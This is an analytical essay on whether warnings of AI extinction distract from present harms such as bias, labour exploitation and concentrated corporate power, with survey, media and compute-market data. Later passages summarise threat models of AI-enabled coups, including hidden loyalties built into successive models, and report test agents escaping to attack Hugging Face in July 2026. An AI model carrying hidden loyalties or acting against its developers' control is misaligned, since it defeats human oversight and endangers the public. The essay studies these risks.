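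Swoboda and colleagues' weakest evidence is about what companies choose to discuss. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". The company was apologising after a scandal, which is poor evidence of what it talks about when it can pick the subject. They also cite OpenAI whistleblowers, who complained to the American securities regulator that the company's agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks. If the complaint was accurate, the agreements are an example of the informational power that worried the critics. Swoboda and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters may demand more of it.

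California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Politicians who heard a lot about extinction evidently still acted on other subjects. However, even a vetoed bill takes up hearings and votes, so outcomes alone can't show how legislators spent their time.

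Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention and money are not always zero-sum. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of a model's training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

The claim that people actually make is harder to refute than this formal version, because it needs only one of the four effects to work on one audience, not all four. Swoboda and colleagues also mostly show that the critics haven't proved their case. Finding out whether it is false requires measuring attention.

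### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out the public's other concerns about AI. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describes three online experiments from the first half of 2024. They divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

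Participants then rated AI's existential risks, its immediate risks and its benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how much it mattered, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

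| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

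Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. An asterisk marks the results that were still significant at the usual 5% level after the correction.

People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also thought it was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. Whatever people had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

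The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. The p-value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies that the true effect was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Study 3 is also stronger evidence because it was larger and asked participants to rate every statement, while Study 2 gave each participant one at random. Even a simple average of the two studies gives a fall of only about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

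Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally on a ten-point scale. The scale was probably too blunt to capture their views on the worst outcomes, since they presumably care more about the end of humanity than about biased software.

The paper's title is bolder than its results. Hoes and Gilardi found that one worry doesn't push another out of a reader's mind, at least not straight away. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiment can't show what months of such news would do. It also added headlines without taking any away, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front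 page has to move another story off it.

### Did anyone ask about power?

Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation, job losses and deepfake pornography among AI's immediate harms. They do not name concentration of power or report any result for it. Their second study measured the "perceived power of AI", but this means the power of the technology, not of the people who own it. Their experiments therefore don't show whether stories about extinction make readers think less about who controls AI.

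Concern about power may not behave like concern about jobs. In a story about a rogue AI, the machine is the main actor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that treating AI systems as people can lead organisations to overstate the systems' independence and obscure the human decisions behind them. A reader might finish a rogue-AI story just as worried about losing her job, but less inclined to ask who decided to release the model. Or she might ask what gives a private company the right to build something that could kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test which reaction occurs with two more questions, one on how much control a few companies have over AI and one on whether governments should limit that control.

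### What editors print

The critics' best reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that a survey of readers cannot show what editors or lawmakers left out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts this, treating the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but saying that they leave open questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

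*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o summarised and classified the negative effects of AI that each article mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks and threats to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.24% covered existential risks.

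This gives a rough upper limit on how much coverage extinction could have displaced. If each of those roughly 1,180 articles had discussed only extinction and replaced an article about a present harm, coverage of present harms would have been about 7% lower than it could have been. GPT-4o may have missed up to three in ten of the existential risks it should have found, which would raise the figure to about 10%. The real loss was probably smaller, since many articles cover several risks and some editors would have used the space for other subjects, such as sport.

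An average over almost three years could hide a much larger effect in a single week, such as the one after the extinction statement. A count of articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, so it is weak evidence about newspapers that many officials read. It does give some support to one of the critics' complaints. Environmental damage, which "Stochastic Parrots" had warned about, appeared in only 1.86% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk, though the count can't show that coverage of existential risk caused this difference.

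Right-leaning outlets in the sample mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%). If extinction crowded out present harms, we would expect right-leaning outlets to cover those harms less in general. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that in the United States, articles in right-leaning outlets were less likely than those in left-leaning ones to cover socioeconomic and environmental harms (25.7% compared with 36.7%), but more likely to cover discrimination and toxic content (36.1% compared with 24.9%). Many of the latter were complaints that AI was biased against conservatives. The outlets' politics seem to explain these choices better than a shortage of space does.

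These two studies are the best counts of what the press covers, but neither has a figure for power, the subject that the critics most want covered. When the team sorted 1,060 effects by hand for the 27-country study, they found enough about power to create a category called "Structure & Power Risks". GPT-4o was poor at recognising it, so they left it out of the published shares. The companion study reports only seven broad categories, none of which is about power alone.

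### Searches and grants in 2023

Before any of these studies, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs of distraction in public data. In late 2023 he complained that people on both sides asserted their view without checking it, and he said he was closer to the pessimists. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his results for much of their case.

Grunewald first compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for present harms and the people who campaign against them, using a simple statistical model to control for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in Emily Bender was about 0.4 standard deviations higher, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, was about 0.3 higher. This makes sense because journalists who write about a warning usually look for someone to dispute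 it. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest exception was copyright, where interest was about 0.3 standard deviations lower.

He admitted that the model was unrealistic, since other events can affect both kinds of search. The exception is still interesting because copyright is one of the current disputes in which AI companies have the most money at stake, and critics had said that talk of extinction would help the companies there. But searches for copyright rose over the year as a whole, so if talk of extinction held them back, the effect was small.

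He then looked at grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, Gebru's organisation, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

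These grants rule out the worst version of the claim, in which funders abandoned present harms as soon as extinction was in the news, but they don't show what the foundations would have given without that coverage. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, as Grunewald acknowledged, so decisions announced in August may have reflected the mood of the previous winter. A better test would follow individual donors over several years and compare how they divided their money before and after 2023. In September 2026 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still listed funding among the open questions.

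AI researchers don't seem to be preoccupied with extinction either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, in which many researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Researchers can give that estimate when asked and still spend most of their time thinking about other problems, such as unreliable software.

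### What lawmakers work on

Lawmakers matter most to the distraction claim because they, unlike readers, can limit the power of companies. Grunewald counted the Bletchley Park summit as some evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues similarly defend the agenda, arguing that a global summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That is reasonable, but the growing power of a few American companies is also a global problem.

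Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, regulations and executive actions. The documents address governance risks and the security and robustness of AI systems more often than most social, economic and environmental risks.

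This resembles what the critics predicted but doesn't confirm it, because documents about security and robustness need not be about extinction. A rule that protects hospital software from hackers would count towards these topics even if the officials who wrote it had never heard of superintelligence. The period also begins three years before the open letters. A test of the claim would compare documents from before and after the spring of 2023 to see whether the share on subjects such as labour, surveillance or competition fell. It would also need to cover proposals that never became documents, since a successful distraction would keep some from getting that far.

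Public concern also doesn't pass automatically to lawmakers. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared how the American public and federal policymakers talked about AI over time. He found that policymakers paid more attention to AI in general after the public did. But the public influenced policymakers' attention to AI's ethical implications only when the public talked about the economy. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes similar results from official consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, and policymakers rarely showed whether the comments had made any difference.

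These findings support the critics' reply to Hoes and Gilardi, since readers can stay worried about bias while their representatives do nothing about it. But they also suggest that lawmakers neglected such worries for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction. If officials seldom act on what the public says about ethics, that alone could explain a shortage of bills on the subject.

### Worries that rise together

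Many people who reject the distraction claim think that worrying about one danger of AI tends to make people worry more about others. Someone who learns that AI can be dangerous in one way has some reason to suspect that it is dangerous in other ways too. Concern about immediate harms rose in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, which fits this view, although the rise was smaller and no longer significant in the third.

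The pessimists' own discussions also suggest that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out other concerns. *From Paperclips to Bombs* analysed posts on Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong, and found that the discussion moved towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most writers discussed both tangible and existential risks. If even they didn't treat present and future dangers as competing concerns, there is less reason to expect the public to do so.

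In 2023 Arvind Narayanan signed a reply to the extinction statement, calling for more attention to present risks. After Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished individuals' opinions from the influence of organised campaigns on policy, and said that the fear of distraction had not proved correct for the campaigns either. In his view, people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. When President Trump rescinded the order, its provisions on bias ended along with those on dangerous models, which fits Narayanan's account.

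This is an expert's interpretation of events, not a measurement, but his earlier position gave him good reason to notice distraction if there was any.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by people who work for campaign and advocacy groups, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. A theme that moves so few people is unlikely to crowd out other public concerns. But an organisation that spends its whole budget on that theme may miss the chance to build public pressure for any kind of regulation, including the kind it wants.

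The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two worries are about different things. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts the usual picture of a sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken societies until they can no longer recover from a shock. If she is right, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power could lead to an existential catastrophe, so work on them is also work on existential risk. That would remove much of the rivalry in principle, but perhaps not in practice, because a pessimist who expects superintelligence within five years will still want the money spent on that risk.

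Two worries can also rise together yet call for opposite policies. Letting only a few licensed companies train the most powerful models might reassure someone who fears extinction and alarm someone who fears concentrated power. Both people would say in a survey that they were very worried about AI, and an article quoting them would count as coverage of both risks, but a legislator voting on the licensing rule would have to side with one of them.

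## 2025 and 2026: how concentrated power over AI is, and who in each camp addresses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The figure supports critics who say that a few American firms control AI. But the firms that own the chips don't always build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. How concentrated AI looks therefore depends on whether one measures who owns the chips or who builds the models.

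### Chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second compared with the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates rely on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, not to the developer that uses them.

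Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these come from chips Google designed, so it depends much less on Nvidia than the other four companies do. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

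Nvidia in turn depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, which gives them some bargaining power. These figures don't measure how much the industry relies on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design.

### Cloud computing, and an index of concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one large firm and many small ones scores higher than a market with the same number of equal firms.

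Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage. The table applies the index to their worldwide revenue, using figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group that appear in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*.

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
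| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 3% | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 2% | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2% | 4 |
| Total | 76% | 1,342 |

Other firms have the remaining 24%. If none of them has more than 3%, they add at most 72 points, so the index lies between about 1,340 and 1,415. A market with seven equal firms would have roughly the same score. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing is well below that threshold.

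Concentration in the cloud has also fallen slightly. A year earlier, the three leaders had market shares of 29%, 20% and 13%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and together contributed 1,410 points. In 2026 they contributed 1,293, mainly because Amazon lost market share while Google gained it. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the three a combined 67% for the second quarter of 2026, but the individual shares it lists add up to 63%. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

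The index probably makes the cloud look more competitive than it is for AI. Only about a third of the $167.7 billion that customers spent in the quarter went on AI services, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and nobody has published each company's share of that third. The index also treats every firm as independent, including Anthropic, although Amazon and Google have both invested in it and provide most of its computing power. Adding Anthropic's 2% share to Google's 16% would raise the index by 64 points (2 × 16 × 2). A company with a quarter of the market can also have a strong hold over its existing customers if moving their data elsewhere is expensive.

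### Models and money

No single developer dominates the use of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimate for DeepMind could be off by more than half a million in either direction, so DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

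OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five frontier labs together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs the systems that select posts and advertisements on Google's and Meta's services.

The lead in model quality changes hands often. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The competition is real, but very few firms take part in it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test.

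Open-weight models are the best evidence that control over AI isn't confined to a few companies. Their developers publish the numbers that define the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or change it. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its own open model, just ahead of two other Chinese models but nearly 12 points behind Opus 5.5. Chinese firms own only a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, so a company evidently doesn't need to own the most chips to build a strong model.

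Money is a higher barrier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget and more than a quarter of the current annualised revenue of Amazon's cloud business. Few newcomers could raise as much, and those that did would pay a large part of it to the companies that own the data centres. Concentration is therefore greatest among the owners of hardware, who can profit whichever laboratory has the best model.

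### Belief in AGI as a reason to accumulate

The AI Now Institute thinks that belief in AGI helps produce this concentration. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, presents AI as fundamentally about the power of large technology companies, whether or not the technology works. It notes that most of the start-ups that looked set to disrupt the market in 2023 failed to do so, and that OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded with money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

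The report's chapter on AGI, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, describes how belief in AGI might work in AI companies' favour. A goal this vague and enormous can justify almost any harm. When lawmakers asked Eric Schmidt about the damage AI does to the climate, he answered that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AI offers a better chance. The promise of AGI also attracts investment, and because companies pursue AGI by building ever larger models, the money strengthens those that already have the data and computing power. If a government believes AGI is coming anyway, it has a reason to help its own firms build it first and an excuse not to regulate them.

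Most of the evidence for this is statements by executives and officials. They show that people use AGI as an argument, but not how much companies would have invested without that argument. OpenAI's early emails are stronger evidence, because the founders' belief in AGI led directly to their plan for a company that could pay for the hardware. Google and Meta had other reasons to build data centres, since better recommendations bring in advertising revenue whether or not AGI arrives.

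The AI Now Institute also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought in early 2025 that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Investors can still put large sums into the promise of AGI when most researchers doubt it. If the researchers turn out to be wrong, the concentration of power will matter even more.

The report's claim that no profit-making uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon" looks weaker now. AI companies' revenue has grown rapidly since then, so customers clearly find some uses worth paying for. That growth doesn't prove that the companies make a profit, and the market could still be the bubble that the institute describes.

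The same chapter argues, as other critics do, that people who warn of extinction make the industry's products seem more powerful than they are. It also says they encourage an arms race with China and reduce the debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Its example is America's export controls on chips. The example is weak because the controls interrupted Nvidia's sales to China, though they may also have protected American developers from Chinese rivals.

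Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered AI since 2018, makes a related case in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. In an interview about the book, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she calls the quest for AGI "a faith-based idea" and compares AI companies with colonial empires. She argues that empires combined capitalism with an ideology that justified taking things from other people, and that AGI is the AI industry's ideology. She says she can't tell whether Sam Altman believes in that ideology or just finds it useful.

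Hao's best evidence is her reporting on workers. In Kenya she met people OpenAI had contracted to help build a filter for its models. They read some of the worst material on the internet, as well as similar material generated by OpenAI's own models, and suffered psychological trauma. Another worker, Winnie, rated chatbot answers for a platform called Remotasks. She never knew which company she worked for. She waited months for tasks, and when they came she worked up to 22 hours in a day to feed her children.

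This is strong evidence of exploitation, but weaker evidence that the pursuit of AGI caused it. Hao herself says that social media companies' moderators suffered similar trauma, and those companies were not trying to build AGI. The pursuit of AGI better explains the scale of Altman's plans, which seems hard to justify for a chatbot business. He has said he wants 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, about 45 times New York City's average electricity use, at a cost of around $10 trillion.

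The blogger Andy Masley pointed out that Hao's book greatly overstated how much water a planned Google data centre in Chile would use compared with the local population. Hao acknowledged that the error came from a confusion of units.

Hao would prefer specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold shows that useful AI doesn't have to be general. But its developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google, which has a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so a shift to smaller, specialised models would not by itself spread power more widely.

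Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues more broadly that left-wing writers dismiss what AI can do and so leave the discussion of its future to the right. Its examples include the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls language models a "spicy autocomplete machine", and similar lines from four magazines. These are selected quotations, and the article names Senator Bernie Sanders as an exception. Still, such dismissal is a real problem for anyone who campaigns against concentrated power, because readers who hear that AI mostly doesn't work have less reason to care who owns it.

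### How people could lose power without a takeover

Pessimists have written about power at length too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever rebelled and AI progress was never sudden.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies and states need people. Roughly 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. This dependence protects people's interests in ways that voting alone does not.

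AI could gradually remove ordinary people's influence over companies and governments. If machines do most of the work, workers will have less money to spend, so companies will have less reason to make what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits could ignore its citizens, as an oil state can, because it wouldn't need their taxes. Automated police and soldiers would not disobey orders. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, since companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

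Kulveit and colleagues differ from the AI Now Institute about who could end up with power. They accept that a small group of people might gain control, but they also think that power could pass to AI systems, leaving even executives and politicians as figureheads. They suggest tracking this shift by measuring AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Until somebody collects such figures, their argument explains how power could shift but not how far it has shifted.

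In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He points out that people have organised against technologies they disliked, and borrows a historian's image of technology as opening a door that people may decline to walk through. He expects serious conflict before AI becomes dominant, and uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people bring about because they expect advanced AI.

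He is right that societies rarely drift into disaster without resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. They predict that companies and countries that refuse to use AI will lose out to those that do, and that strikes and protests will lose their force once employers and governments can manage without people. If so, the outcome depends on when people resist, because they can do so most effectively while employers and governments still need their work.

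### How a few people could seize power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the danger of a sudden takeover by humans. Its report on coups argues that AI could let a handful of people, or even one, overthrow a democracy. It identifies three ways in which AI would make this easier:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** Military and government leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them, so a coup would no longer need human supporters.
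- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its AI workforce build hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on, until it reached systems that an army uses.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the best models for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself.

All of these require AI far more capable than today's, and the report gives no measured probability for them. It gives more detail on how access could narrow. Training costs are rising, and the first company to automate its own research might gain a large lead. Governments might also merge laboratories into one secure project. Company executives could demand unrestricted use of a model that staff and customers can use only with safeguards.

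A model that does exactly what its developers intend would be ideal for a coup if they intended one, so solving alignment, the technical problem that most worries pessimists, could make the danger of a coup worse. In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that misalignment and coups can also combine, because plotters who rely on AI to seize power will be poorly placed to stop it from keeping that power.

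Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants companies to state in their models' rules and government contracts that the models will not help with coups. A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard this could be. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said that the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which could drive away other customers. Anthropic's refusal restrained the state, but it also meant that a private company was deciding how the military could use a product it had bought. Anyone who distrusts both the state and the company has reason to want a legislature to set the limits.

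These two works show that some pessimists write about power, but not how much of the pessimists' effort goes into the subject. Both deal mostly with power that someone might gain later, and they contain little about Winnie's working conditions.

### Markets and open models as protection

Optimists, including the effective accelerationists, usually rely on competition to restrain the powerful. Marc Andreessen wants open-source AI to spread freely so that start-ups can challenge large companies. In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

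Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't raise the model's price, withdraw it or change what it refuses to do. Customers can switch to another host, and researchers can examine the model without asking permission. Open models that are nearly as good as the best also limit what anyone can charge for a closed one.

Zuckerberg had a commercial interest, since Meta didn't sell access to its models and stood to gain if its rivals couldn't charge much for theirs. That doesn't make his argument wrong. A bigger weakness is that publication is voluntary. A company could publish last year's model and keep its best one for itself, which is the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

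### Remedies that conflict

The proposals address different kinds of power, and some would make another group's problem worse.

| Remedy | Who favours it | Power it could reduce | Problem it could worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | AI Now Institute | Market, infrastructure | A race between more developers |
| Public ownership | Schneier and Sanders | Market, infrastructure | Control by the state |
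| Labour organisation | AI Now Institute | Employers' power to impose AI on staff | Slower arrival of AI's benefits |
| Oversight of developers | Forethought, AI Now Institute | Informational, military | Costs that small firms can't afford |
| Open release | Many optimists | Market, informational | Misuse that nobody can stop |

Whether antitrust action speeds up a race depends on what the authorities break up. Making Google sell its cloud business would reduce its control of infrastructure without creating another developer of advanced models. Splitting DeepMind into two competing laboratories would create another developer, which would alarm many pessimists. Forethought prefers several leading projects to one, but accepts a single project if other dangers make it necessary.

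Schneier and Sanders want public AI to compete with commercial products, and the AI Now Institute also wants public investment so that people depend less on large companies. A national project that replaced the private laboratories would instead give whoever ran the government control of the only advanced AI. Redistribution through a universal income could similarly weaken democracy even if it relieved poverty. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if citizens came to live on payments from a state funded by AI companies, they would lose their economic leverage over the state while it gained leverage over them.

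The AI Now Institute considers organised labour the clearest protection against AI companies. Google's staff helped end a Pentagon contract in 2018, so this can work. But workers don't always use their power to restrain their employers; OpenAI's employees used theirs in 2023 to bring Altman back. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers' power will shrink as AI improves, which is a reason to negotiate lasting rights now. Optimists could object that unions might use those rights to block tools that would help patients or customers.

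Forethought and the AI Now Institute both support oversight. Forethought wants companies to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and wants auditors to look for secret loyalties. The institute wants outsiders to evaluate the companies instead of letting them assess themselves. These demands are compatible, even though Forethought fears a coup and the institute fears the power companies already have. But the cost of audits could lead to regulatory capture, and a government that inspects every model could punish developers it dislikes.

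Publishing a model's weights conflicts most directly with the pessimists' remedies, because nobody can recall a published model and users can strip out its safeguards. It does help outsiders look for hidden loyalties, though they may also need the training data. Forethought instead proposes sharing advanced abilities with several independent institutions, which someone would have to choose. This would prevent a monopoly while keeping the most dangerous tools from the general public.

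Open release also does little to change who owns the hardware. A hospital could run Xiaomi's model without permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it might well rent the computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

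## July to October 2026: escaped test agents, calls for a slowdown and the charge of distraction renewed

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. (An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a task without step-by-step instructions.) OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Over the next three months, people in every camp cited the attack as evidence that they had been right.

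### Two letters in one week

Twenty-five technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called on 24 July for wider use of open-weight models. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they argue that open models lower prices, let customers control their own data, and give defenders of computer systems tools as good as the attackers'. They accept that a developer can't control a model after releasing it. They want the government to widen access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thinks the group wanted to discourage the American government from limiting open models on safety grounds.

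More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. The signatories came to include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, only Oracle is missing from the list.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprints the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In about 150 words, it makes one request, that the American government "support an international effort to develop the technical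 and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown.

Mowshowitz also quotes a count showing that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or roughly 4% of the three workforces together. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what most staff think, though it attracted many of the most senior researchers. It was also not independent of the companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

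OpenAI signed the first letter and endorsed the second. The two positions are consistent if the slowdown applies only to the most advanced models and open models stay well behind them. If open models caught up, a slowdown would achieve little unless it covered them too, which would be the kind of restriction the first letter opposes.

Some pessimists thought the employees had been too timid. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the opening sentence, in which the signatories write that a much better future "is not guaranteed". He said experts were arguing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that a bridge with such odds of collapsing would close at once.

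### What the agents did, and what it proves

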